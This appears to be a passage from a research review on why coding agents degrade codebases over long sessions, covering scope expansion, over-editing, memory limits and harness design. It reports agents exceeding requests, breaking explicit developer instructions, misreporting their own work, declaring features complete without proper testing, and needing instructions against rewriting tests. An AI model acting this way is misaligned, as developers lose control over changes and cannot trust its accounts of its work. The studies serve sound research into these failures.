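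On a subset of 15 chains, all five models did worse when they made the changes in sequence. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell from 66.25% of changes to 43.75%, and GPT 5.2 Chat's fell from 56.25% to 48.75%. Shastry and colleagues attribute the drop partly to buggy and inefficient code from earlier steps.

The analysis of failures in SWE-STEPS suggests that the conversation mattered at least as much as the inherited code. Another model sorted the 45 changes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in sequence, and in 20 of them the agent had confused the current request with an earlier one. In one case, it was supposed to fix a bug in how the pandas library handles nested data, but it saw test results left over from an earlier request and worked on that feature again. Cleaner code would not have prevented this. SWE-STEPS shows that tests on isolated changes overstate how well agents do in a long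 session, but it can't separate the effect of inherited code from the effect of a crowded context window.

The agents' code also tended to become more complex than the developers' code for the same changes, but this did not always stop the agents from completing later changes. Gemini 3 Pro completed all seven changes from a project called Haystack in sequence, even as the estimated technical debt in its code rose well above that in the developers' code. Seven changes may be too few to show whether that debt makes later changes harder.

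### Projects that adopted Cursor

Real projects run for long enough, but nobody randomly assigns them to use an agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the adopters after adoption with the change in the other projects over the same period. This isolates Cursor's effect only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

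Adopters added 28.6% more lines of code on average, but nearly all the gain came in the first two months. The increase in commits was not statistically significant. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high after the burst of new code ended. The share of duplicated lines did not rise significantly, unlike in SlopCodeBench.

The 42% refers to the complexity of the whole codebase, which goes up whenever a project grows. In a separate analysis that allowed for codebase size, adopting Cursor raised complexity by only about 9% and had no significant effect on warnings. Most of the apparent decline in quality therefore came from having more code.

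It is also doubtful that complexity caused the slowdown. He and his colleagues found that projects added less code after their complexity rose, but they estimate that complexity would have to increase by about 300% to cancel out the speed Cursor adds. They think it highly plausible that many developers tried Cursor, got frustrated and stopped using it. The speed gain persisted in months when developers were still editing Cursor's configuration files, although those may simply have been the projects' busier months.

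The researchers also used these configuration files to identify adopters, so they couldn't tell how much each team used the tool. A team might also adopt Cursor just as it starts working intensively on new features, and matching projects by their past activity would not reveal that. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and its agent became the default mode only in February 2025. The results therefore describe older models under closer supervision and may not apply to agents that run alone for hours.

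### Merged code over time

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) used more recent data. They tracked individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026, recording when a later commit changed or deleted a line and what the commit was for.

Overall, later commits changed agent-written lines at 1.11 times the rate of human-written lines, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.45, so there was no clear difference. The rate of corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, was 1.49 times as high for agent-written lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed only 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human lines. People made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code.

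The finding that agents' code needs more correction depends on sorting commits by purpose, which is easy to get wrong. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeated the analysis on data from 215 other projects. It again found no significant overall difference, but whether agents' code needed more correction depended on how the commits were sorted. Simple keyword rules agreed with human labels far less often than language models did. Xia and Miller used keyword rules, with a language model for unclear cases, and their labels matched a human's almost perfectly in a check of 100 commits. The higher rate of correction is plausible but needs confirming with other methods.

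Other studies of merged code also disagree. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and found that none of five agents caused more follow-up work per line than people did. Developers reversed Codex's changes about half as often as human ones, but reversed changes by Devin, a more autonomous agent, about 1.3 times as often. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues review, found that agents' pull requests were more likely to need a fix within 30 days. Part of the trouble is that code may change little because it works, because nobody uses it or because developers are afraid to touch it.

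Xia and Miller also looked at why agents' code changed more, relative to human code, in some projects than in others. Of six project characteristics, only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant link to this difference. When that share was 10 percentage points higher, the rate of change was about 6% higher.

That link is uncertain. The estimate for going from full review to none was a factor of 1.75, with an interval from 1.01 to 3.04, and the six characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. The measure also counts every later change, including new features. Teams that skip review may be in more of a hurry, give agents vaguer instructions or work on more experimental software, and any of these could produce the same pattern. The finding justifies testing whether review reduces later work, but doesn't show that it does.

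## Why agents change more than they were asked to

An agent asked to fix one bug may also rename variables, add checks for invalid input or reorganise the surrounding code. Making changes or adding features beyond the request is called scope expansion. Agents' patches are often more than twice as large as developers' patches for the same task, but much of the difference is tests, so size alone exaggerates the problem.

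### How a small fix grows

Suppose a developer reports that the billing program's export leaves out invoices dated on the last day of the month. The code keeps an invoice only if its date is `<` the end of the month, so the fix is to add one character, changing `<` to `<=`. To find that line, the agent has to read the code around it, where it notices that two other functions work out the end of the month in their own ways. It moves the calculation into one shared function. One of the old versions used a different time zone, so the shared function needs an extra setting, and all the code that calls it has to change. The agent also adds a check for invalid dates, which brings the patch to 90 lines across five files.

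Each of these edits is easy to justify. The developer gave the agent a goal but didn't say where to stop, and the repeated date calculation is technical debt. The tests also pass with either patch, so nothing in the loop favours the smaller one. The larger patch makes more work for the developer, who now has to check that every report still uses the right time zone.

In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put a one-line error into a short Python function and asked 20 models to fix it, five times each. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The one-line fix passed the same five tests. How much unnecessary code a model adds varies widely. Among the models that always passed, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

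### How much of the extra code is unneeded

Agents that work on whole projects also commonly produce large patches. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared successful patches from 28 systems with the developers' patches for the same issues. The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers did. Systems that revised their patches over several rounds changed 406% more lines on average, compared with 96% more for those that didn't. The systems differed in many other ways, so the revisions may not explain the gap.

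A patch's size is a poor guide to whether the extra lines were needed. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) looked for unneeded changes in 7,660 successful patches by 18 recent models. They undid one block of changed lines at a time, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did. Outside test files, the ratio was 1.09. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation another 13%. On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unnecessary, slightly less than the 14% in developers' patches.

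The comparison with developers depends on how one defines "needed", because a task's tests miss some of the behaviour that the task requires. Goel and colleagues also tried counting a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. With this change of standard, agents went from 2.3 percentage points better than developers to 4.5 points worse. However, the second standard favours developers because it uses their own patches to define which blocks are needed.

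Unneeded code can be harmful, so reviewers can't skip it. In the researchers' checks, 89% of the unneeded blocks changed what the program did, for example by making it raise an error on certain inputs.

The agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while building the fix and 4% while exploring or debugging. Most of it was already there when their own tests first passed, so stopping them at that point would have prevented little of it. In the billing example, the agent would probably write the check for invalid dates as part of its first attempt, rather than add it after fixing the bug.

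Agents left more unneeded code on longer tasks. On DeepSWE, where they mostly built new features, about 20% of their code blocks were unneeded, and code made up 58% of the extra edits. Developers' patches had about the same share of unneeded blocks. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code, so stronger models won't necessarily fix the problem.

### When the right answer is to change nothing

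*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on bugs that are already fixed. Its benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each agent gets the original bug report and a project with the developers' fix already applied. The agents could add tests or documentation, but any other change to the code counted as a failure. Real projects have many outdated reports like these, because users report the same bug more than once and developers don't always close reports after a fix.

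The five models changed the code anyway in 35–65% of tasks, even though they could run the program and see the fix in the project's history. The researchers then varied the instructions for two of the models, and the table shows how often each one made an unnecessary change.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
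| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and change nothing if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug didn't help unless the instructions also said that they could leave the code alone. With or without that permission, Sonnet 4.6 found in about 80% of runs that the bug was gone. But without it, the model made unnecessary changes nearly twice as often, so it must sometimes have edited the code even after finding that the bug was gone. More reasoning barely helped GPT-5.4 mini, which left the code alone in 61.5% of tasks at the lowest effort setting and 65.8% at the highest.

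In 87.1% of the runs where Sonnet 4.6 saw only the bug report and made unnecessary changes, it fixed a similar problem instead of the reported one. Some of those problems may have been real, but FixedBench still counts fixing them as a failure. Its results therefore measure how often agents go beyond the request, not how often they do damage.

The most effective prompt, which allowed agents to change nothing, also made them leave broken code alone more often. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues replaced the developers' fix with a weaker model's failed attempt, so the code still needed work. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 left the broken code alone in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the prompt, the figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

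Both models edited working code more often than broken code, which a simple tendency to act doesn't explain. The failed attempts came from harder tasks, so they aren't fully comparable with the working code, but the agents seem to have had trouble telling whether the code worked. Newer models have since replaced all five models and may do better.

### What developers complain about

Benchmarks can't show how often scope expansion bothers people in practice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. Using a language model, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. Two experts checked 200 of these episodes and judged 93% genuine. The researchers sorted the episodes into seven categories, and an episode could belong to more than one.

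| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction or constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request on its own initiative | 10.2% |
| Ran faulty commands | 2.9% |

When agents overreached, they often treated a question as permission to edit. One developer, who wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape, asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the shape of the slides instead of explaining. In other cases, agents given a narrow task added infrastructure or changed the program's architecture.

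The 10.2% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It excludes extra code that developers didn't notice, removed without complaint, or were happy to keep. Some scope expansion is also counted in other categories. When one developer asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, the agent expanded it into a full migration workflow, which Tang and colleagues counted as breaking a constraint.

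Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per developer message fell. Overreach also made up a smaller share of episodes, so complaints about it became rarer. Broken constraints and false reports made up a larger share, but they may not have become more frequent, because the total was falling. Part of the overall decline may come from a change in tools. Developers using command-line agents complained less than half as often per message as those using agents inside a code editor, and command-line sessions became more common over the period.

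### Refactorings mixed into bug fixes

Refactoring is a common and sometimes extreme form of scope expansion. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source project in which someone asked an agent to remove three lines of dead code. The agent changed 16,881 lines across 89 files.

That case isn't typical. Tian and colleagues looked for refactorings in 3,691 agent patches for 128 Java issues that weren't mainly requests for refactoring. They found at least one in 21.4% of the agents' patches, compared with 36.7% of the developers'. Developers also made more refactorings per patch, with an average of 1.75 compared with 0.66 for agents. The agents mostly made small changes, such as naming part of a long expression, while developers more often split up functions. In SlopCodeBench, too, agents kept adding code but rarely reorganised it. An agent can do more than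 it was asked to and still leave out restructuring that the program needs.

Agents' patches were also less likely to compile (translate into a program that can run) if they contained a refactoring. The odds were 58% lower after allowing for task difficulty, patch size and other differences. Refactorings that changed methods, Java's term for functions that belong to a class, had the clearest link to failure. In one case, the agent added an input to an existing method, and the code no longer compiled because another part of the library required the original version. The successful patches added a new method and left the old one in place.

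Tian and colleagues built RefUntangle to repair such patches. It uses a language model to check whether the fix needs each refactoring and whether the refactoring is safe. The tool keeps refactorings that are necessary and safe, repairs those that are necessary but unsafe, and removes the rest. In one patch for Google's Gson library, the agent had written the right fix but had also overwritten the top of the file with unrelated test code. RefUntangle removed the test code and kept the fix, and the patch then passed every test.

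Tian and colleagues ran RefUntangle on patches that had not solved their issue and that the model judged to need repair. Averaged over two models, the share that compiled rose from 19.3% to 38.3%. It rose from 18.9% to 47.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 19.8% to 29.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. But only 2.8% of the patches solved the issue after repair. They compared the results only with the original patches, so some of the improvement may come from giving a model a second try rather than from the judgments about refactoring. DeepSeek found an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 71% of the patches that contained refactoring, but Gemini in only 50%. The study covers only Java and models that are now well out of date.

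Goel and colleagues tried more general ways to remove unneeded code. When they asked agents to justify each part of their patches and drop anything they couldn't justify, the agents dropped 36% of the unneeded blocks, and about two thirds of what they dropped was unneeded. The researchers also tried automatically removing every block that the available tests didn't require. This caught 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the removed blocks were needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved the task.

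### Which explanations have evidence

The strongest evidence is for the wording of the request. Zhu and colleagues ran 50 model configurations with two prompts that were identical except for one clause, which asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". They measured excess editing with this formula:

excess = d(model's version, buggy code) − d(minimal fix, buggy code)

Here d is the number of token (word or symbol) insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The extra clause lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, and the models fixed slightly more bugs. In a related experiment, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that removing the statement of what Claude Code was authorised to do raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%.

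Vague requests can't be the whole explanation, because about two thirds of the excess remained after Zhu and colleagues added the clause. The largest group of complaints in the session study was about agents breaking developers' explicit instructions. Luo and colleagues also found that systems explicitly told to keep patches small produced patches about as large as other systems did. This comparison is weaker evidence than Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because designers may add such instructions to the systems that need them most.

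Gloaguen and colleagues explain their results by an "action bias", a tendency to act even when doing nothing would be right. The best support for it is that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes edited code after recognising that the bug was gone. But the term mostly describes the behaviour without explaining it, and it doesn't explain why the same models left so much broken code alone. Similarly, the session study attributes 67% of the overreach episodes to "scope overreach", which only renames the behaviour.

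Training is a plausible deeper cause. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that agents learn to act because nearly all their training tasks require a change, but they didn't test this. Zhu and colleagues tested whether rewards affect the size of edits, using two versions of a small model with 4 billion parameters. The first earned a reward only for passing tests. The second also lost reward for extra edits. A passing answer earned it 0.1 minus the answer's excess, and a failing answer earned −0.2, so a working fix with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. On unfamiliar kinds of bug, the second version had an average excess of 0.050, compared with 0.189 for the first, and fixed slightly more bugs (78.2% against 73.5%).

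This experiment shows that penalizing extra edits can teach a model to make smaller ones, but not that rewards for passing tests made commercial agents expand their tasks. It used short functions rather than whole projects. Tian and colleagues suggest that models may also learn to mix refactorings into fixes by training on human code that does so. They didn't test this, and agents mix the two less often than people do.

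### When a wider change is the right one

Some unrequested work is useful. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the tests that agents added caught 68% of the small bugs the researchers planted in the patched code, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. A developer who asked only for a bug fix might be glad to have the extra tests.

The smallest patch can be the wrong one. Opus 4.5 copied its number-reading code in SlopCodeBench, and the agent in the New York University account patched symptoms. In both cases, the existing code needed changing. A strict instruction to change as little as possible could encourage both mistakes. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues limit their argument to small, local bugs and exclude new features and architectural changes.

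In the billing example, the shared date function might be worth having, but the agent added it without asking and put it in the same patch as the fix. The developer therefore can't easily accept one and reject the other. Tian and colleagues recommend getting the fix working first and doing any refactoring separately.

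## How limited memory makes an agent lose the plan

A coding agent may follow its instructions for an hour and then stop following them because they are no longer in its context window. This helps explain why agents leave features half finished, rebuild code that already exists and declare projects complete too early. Written records reduce these problems. However, agents also duplicate code they can still see, so limited memory only partly explains why codebases grow without a plan.

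### How a decision disappears

Suppose the billing program stores all amounts in cents, and a single function converts them to euros and rounds the result. At the start of a long session, the developer tells the agent to use only that function, because a second conversion elsewhere once made two reports disagree. The agent uses it in the spreadsheet export. Over the next few hours, the agent reads dozens of files and runs hundreds of tests, and the context window fills up. The harness then replaces the early part of the session with a summary, which includes the fact that amounts are in cents but leaves out the rule for converting them. When the developer asks for a monthly report, the agent writes its own conversion. The tests pass because none covers an amount that needs rounding.

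An agent starting a new session has even less information. It can read the conversion function, but the code doesn't show why there should be only one. If the function contains an odd-looking rounding step, the agent may assume the step is a mistake and remove it, or write a simpler function and use that instead. In the next session, the agent then finds two conversions and can't tell which one the developer wanted.

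Long sessions fill the context window quickly. Daniel Vaughan's *Specification Drift and SLUMP* reports that a Codex session on a moderately complex feature can use 150,000–200,000 tokens in 20 to 30 minutes. Agents can also lose track of the plan before the harness removes anything from the window, because a model's performance worsens as its window fills. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, gives this as the reason for most of its advice.

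### Compaction and context resets

When Claude Code compacts a session, the model itself writes a summary of it. According to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party guide, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. The table compares this with a context reset.

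| | Compaction | Context reset |
|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | A summary of the session and, in Claude Code, the five latest files | The code, its version history and any notes |
| What it loses | Details that the summary leaves out | The whole conversation, including reasons that nobody wrote down |
| What it costs | A pause to write the summary, and bad habits from the session may continue | A more complicated harness, plus extra tokens and time for each new session to catch up |

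Both methods require a guess about what the agent will need later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a way to recover from a wrong guess. The harness stores a complete log of the session outside the context window, and the agent can read any part of it. In the billing example, the developer's rule would still be in the log, but the agent would need a reason to look for it.

Codex has a more limited safeguard, the `/goal` command, which sets an objective that stays in place through compaction. This preserves the main aim of a session but not the dozens of smaller decisions the developer makes along the way.

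### Half-finished features and early victory

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes what went wrong when its engineers ran agents in a loop across many context windows. The agents got only a short request, such as "build a clone of claude.ai" (Anthropic's chatbot site). Even with compaction and Opus 4.5, then one of the strongest coding models, they did not produce an app good enough to release.

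The agents tended to attempt the whole app at once. They often ran out of context partway through a feature and left it half built, with no notes. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic app to work again. Compaction didn't prevent this, because its summaries did not always give clear instructions for continuing.

Later in a project, the agents often stopped too early. An agent starting a new session would see that several features already worked and declare the job done. It had no list of what was missing, so this could happen even when its context window wasn't full.

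Agents also marked features as complete without testing them properly. They ran small tests or sent requests to the server, but didn't always notice that a feature failed when someone used it from start to finish.

### Anthropic's remedy

The remedy begins by giving the first session a special prompt. Anthropic calls the agent in this session the initialiser agent, though it has the same model, tools and system prompt as later sessions. It writes a progress file, a list of features and a script that starts the app, then saves a first snapshot in version control, but it does not build the app.

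The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 features. Each entry contained a description, the steps for testing the feature and a field that recorded whether it passed. One entry, for the "New Chat" button, had five steps, from opening the main page to checking that the new conversation appeared in the sidebar. Every feature was initially marked as failing so that the agent wouldn't mistake a partly built app for a finished one in a later session.

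In later sessions, the agent may edit only the pass field. Anthropic's prompt uses strongly worded instructions against removing or rewriting tests, because that could lead to missing or faulty features. Anthropic chose JSON, a strict format for structured data, because the model was less likely to inappropriately overwrite a JSON file than one in Markdown, a format for ordinary text.

In each later session, the agent first checks which folder it is in, reads the progress file and recent commits, and chooses the most important unfinished feature from the list. It then starts the app and runs a basic test, which for the clone meant opening a new chat, sending a message and getting a reply. If the previous session left the app broken, the agent repairs it before adding anything new.

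The agent then works on only one feature. It tests the feature in a browser, as a user would, before marking it as passing. It then commits the code with a descriptive message and updates the progress file. If a change goes badly wrong, the agent can return to an earlier commit that worked. Browser testing greatly improved the results, but it missed some problems. For example, the agent couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

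According to the instructions for *claude autonomous coding*, a demo of the approach, each session after the first takes 5–15 minutes, and building all 200 features takes many hours.

Anthropic still recommends most of these steps in its current documentation, *Prompting best practices*. The November 2025 post reports practical experience but gives no figures comparing projects built with and without the harness. Anthropic told the agents to leave orderly, documented code after each session, but the feature list describes only what a user can do, so an app could pass all 200 entries with the same calculation copied into ten files.

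### "Context anxiety"

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another cause of early stopping. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, which Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't stop this, because the agent continued in the same session. Context resets did, so they became an essential part of the harness.

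According to Anthropic's documentation, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only Claude models that track how much of their context window is left. That may be why Sonnet 4.5 stopped early, but Codex behaved similarly in the New York University account. For harnesses that compact the context automatically, Anthropic suggests telling the model that this will happen and asking it to save its progress and keep working.

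The habit largely disappeared with Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with automatic compaction. The new harness also had a planner and a separate evaluator. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the old resets "dead weight" after the change of model. Anthropic has since retired Sonnet 4.5 from its own platforms.

Resets still have uses. Anthropic's documentation suggests considering a fresh window instead of compaction, because its latest models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. This works best when the files contain everything that matters. An agent starting with a fresh window would not recover the rule about converting cents, because the developer mentioned it only in conversation.

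### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Developers rarely describe a whole program in their first message. In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured how this affects accuracy by having Claude Code and Codex implement the methods from 20 machine-learning papers. In one condition, the agent got the complete paper at the start. In the other, it never saw the paper and got about 60 requests that gradually revealed the same design, starting with a vague idea and later refining or replacing parts of it. The researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy SLUMP, short for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification".

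They divided the 20 designs into 371 components and had a model score each one in the finished code:

- 0 if it was absent
- 1 if it was wrong
- 2 if it was simplified
- 3 if it worked in an equivalent way
- 4 if it closely matched the design

Two people independently scored a sample of 120 results, and about 97% of their scores were within one point of the model's.

A second measure, reuse, is the share of the functions and other parts offered by separate modules that the final program actually uses. The overall score gives both measures equal weight:

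overall = ½ × (average component score / 4) + ½ × reuse

| Agent and condition | Component score (0–4) | Reuse (0–1) | Overall (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, whole paper | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Claude Code, gradual requests | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Codex, whole paper | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Codex, gradual requests | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |

Claude Code scored higher overall on 16 of the 20 papers when it got the whole paper at the start, and Codex did on 14. When the agents didn't get the whole paper at the start, reuse fell by about half for both, which accounts for about two thirds of Claude Code's drop in overall score and nearly all of Codex's.

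One of the papers describes a neural network for modelling large molecules. By the 40th request, the user had settled on a design that updated three kinds of data at each step, including atom coordinates. The agent built this correctly as a separate module. When it later assembled the full model, it bypassed the module and left out the coordinate update, so the component scored 2. When given the whole paper at the start, the same agent kept all three updates and scored 4. Tests would not reliably reveal such a loss, because the agents wrote their own tests and the pass rate had little connection with the overall score.

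Forgetting is only one possible reason for these losses. The requests stated only about two thirds of the components explicitly, and the agent had to infer most of the others, whereas the paper set out the whole design. Knowing what the finished program will contain also makes it easier to write modules that fit together, so even a programmer with a perfect memory might reuse less early code if nobody had said what the later parts would need. Yan and colleagues don't claim to have found a single cause.

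The order in which requirements arrive can matter even in a short conversation. Daniel Vaughan's *SpecPath and Specification-Path Sensitivity* (2026), a blog post about another experiment, gives the example of a developer who refines a requirement over three messages and gets broken code, while a colleague who states the same final requirement once gets working code. Three messages would not normally fill a context window, so the agent has more likely failed to work out which parts of the earlier messages still apply.

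### Do written records help?

Yan and colleagues also built ProjectGuard, which keeps two records outside the context window. One lists the user's decisions, and the other describes which files and functions exist and how they connect. Before each request, ProjectGuard gives the agent a brief with the relevant decisions and the modules it should preserve. It also starts a fresh session when the window is likely to fill up.

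With Claude Code, ProjectGuard raised the average component score from 2.718 to 3.000, recovering 90% of the loss on that measure. The number of components that fully matched the design rose from 118 to 181. The benefit was weaker on the overall score, where the average recovery was 80% but the median was only about 34%. Two papers raised the average with recoveries of 355% and 482%, which means they did far better than when the agent got the whole paper at the start. Five of the 20 papers did worse with ProjectGuard than without it. With Codex, the average recovery was only 21%, although reuse improved on most papers.

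*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Code with and without persistent records, using Claude Sonnet 5 in both cases. In the version with records, the agent records its current problem and working theory, a log of findings and changes, the links it has discovered between files, and approaches that have repeatedly failed. StateHarness turns these into a short brief that the agent consults as it works. It also searches for other files that a change may affect, and if the agent seems stuck, a separate session searches the full log for anything the agent has overlooked.

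The table shows the results on 37 chains of related bugs. It includes LongHorizon-Harness, a more elaborate system that divides the work among a manager, an executor and an auditor.

| | Claude Code | With StateHarness | LongHorizon-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs fixed | 35.1% | 39.5% | 32.5% |
| Regressions | 16 | 23 | 47 |
| Inconsistencies left behind | 60 | 43 | 69 |
| Average time | 300 seconds | 383 seconds | 2,214 seconds |

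With StateHarness, the agent fixed more bugs and left less work unfinished, but it also broke more working features. LongHorizon-Harness took about seven times as long as plain Claude Code and did worse on all three measures of quality, so keeping track of more information doesn't guarantee better code.

On a separate set of refactoring tasks, StateHarness raised the share of chains the agent completed from 29.4% to 35.3%. Those percentages would fit 5 and 6 chains out of 17, so the difference may be a single chain. The gain was clearer on checks of follow-up work, such as correcting documentation and references in other files after a change. The agent passed 95.4% of these checks with StateHarness and 87.0% without it. Memory should help most with this work, because the agent has to remember to return to files it wasn't editing.

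But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of memory. In one case, Claude Code without StateHarness fixed a bug in the sqlglot library and stopped after the relevant tests passed, but its change had caused ten regressions. With StateHarness, the agent made a similarly broad change at first, then reran the tests for the files it had modified, found a failure and narrowed the fix. StateHarness had kept the earlier test results, but it had also instructed the agent to rerun those tests, and the instruction alone might have been enough. The bug-fixing runs also lasted only five or six minutes on average, so they are weak evidence about memory over days of work.

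Two other cases show that a record helps only if the agent acts on it. In one, the tests covered 85.9% of the branches in the code, but the task required 90%. The agent recorded the gap, wrote more tests and reached 98.6%. In the other, the agent was reproducing a method for compressing data and missed both targets. It noted the mismatch and that further adjustment might be needed, but stopped anyway.

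### When the notes are wrong

Outdated notes can also mislead an agent. Suppose the billing project's progress file lists the PDF export as "not started", but a developer built it last week and forgot to update the file. An agent that trusts the file will build a second PDF export. Without the file, it might have searched the code and found the first one.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes contradictory instructions that Anthropic's engineers found in records of their own Claude Code sessions. A single request could contain both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the harness, stored files and the user each supplied instructions. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but doing so took more effort. Anthropic then removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models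 and saw no measurable loss on its coding tests.

That result concerns general instructions, not records of a particular project. Anthropic still advises developers to give Claude Code standing information about a project in a `CLAUDE.md` file, but to keep the file short and use it mainly for pitfalls that aren't obvious from the code. The reason for having only one currency conversion would belong there, but a list of the project's folders would not, because the agent can look those up and the list will eventually be out of date.

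Claude Code now also saves memories automatically, so developers don't have to write them, but poor ones can pile up more easily. In May 2026, Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises what agents have stored. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says the process can apply its changes automatically or leave them for a person to approve. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that it removes duplicate and outdated entries and leaves the original memory intact. The feature's introduction suggests that stale notes are a real problem, but it doesn't show how often they lead to bad code.

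Notes can also grow too long to be useful in full. ProjectGuard's records averaged 390 kilobytes per project with Claude Code, roughly the length of a short novel. The agent then has to work from selected parts, which may leave out details it needs, just as a summary can.

### How much memory explains

Limited memory is a convincing explanation for why agents leave features half-finished without notes, and why new sessions don't know what remains to be done. It is a weaker explanation for decaying code. In the SLUMP study, Codex built the components almost as faithfully when it received requests gradually as when it received the whole paper, but it reused only half as much of its earlier code. It had evidently kept track of what to build. It may have forgotten that some modules existed, but it could have found them by searching the project.

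Agents also duplicate code on tasks too small to strain their memory. According to Anthropic guidance quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Fable 5.2 tended to add to the existing structure on small coding tasks, even when this meant duplicating code. It merged duplicated code in under 10% of runs by default, but much more often when the prompt gave it ownership of the codebase and responsibility for the design. The extra sentence contained no new information about the code, only permission to reorganise it, and sometimes led to related fixes that nobody had asked for.

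Better recall has not stopped the decay either. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 was substantially better than its predecessor at retrieving information from a long context. The later Opus 4.7 still let `main()` decay in SlopCodeBench's forge problem, although the whole function took up very little of a context window. Orlanski and colleagues also found that prompts asking for better code improved the initial quality but didn't stop the erosion. Every stage started a fresh session with its own prompt, so the agents had probably not forgotten the request.

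Keeping more of the past in context can even do harm, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 confused new requests with earlier ones in SWE-STEPS. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, reports that agents held on to their early assumptions and kept following poor strategies. The output of one model, GLM-4.5, became steadily more predictable as its sessions went on, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Those tasks did not involve programming, but a coding agent that settles on a bad design early could get stuck in the same way. A context reset might then help by discarding the reasoning behind the design, although the next session would still start from the same code.

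Even a perfect record contains only the decisions that somebody made. HumanLayer's agents could have had complete notes on all four ways their program exchanged messages and still had no instruction to choose one.

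## Why short-term success wins over long-term design

An agent that remembers the whole plan can still build badly. It may make a mistake early on and build on it for hours before anything visibly breaks. It also copies the code it finds in a project, good or bad. Training commonly rewards coding agents for passing tests, and a program can pass them even if its design will make later changes difficult. Researchers have measured how errors spread and how often working code is badly designed, but the link between these problems and training is still mostly an inference.

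### Many small steps

The simplest model of a long task divides it into n steps, each of which succeeds with probability p. If a single failure ruins the task, then:

chance of success = pⁿ

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

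H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that tenfold, to about 693 steps. Time horizons can therefore grow quickly even when models improve only slightly at each step.

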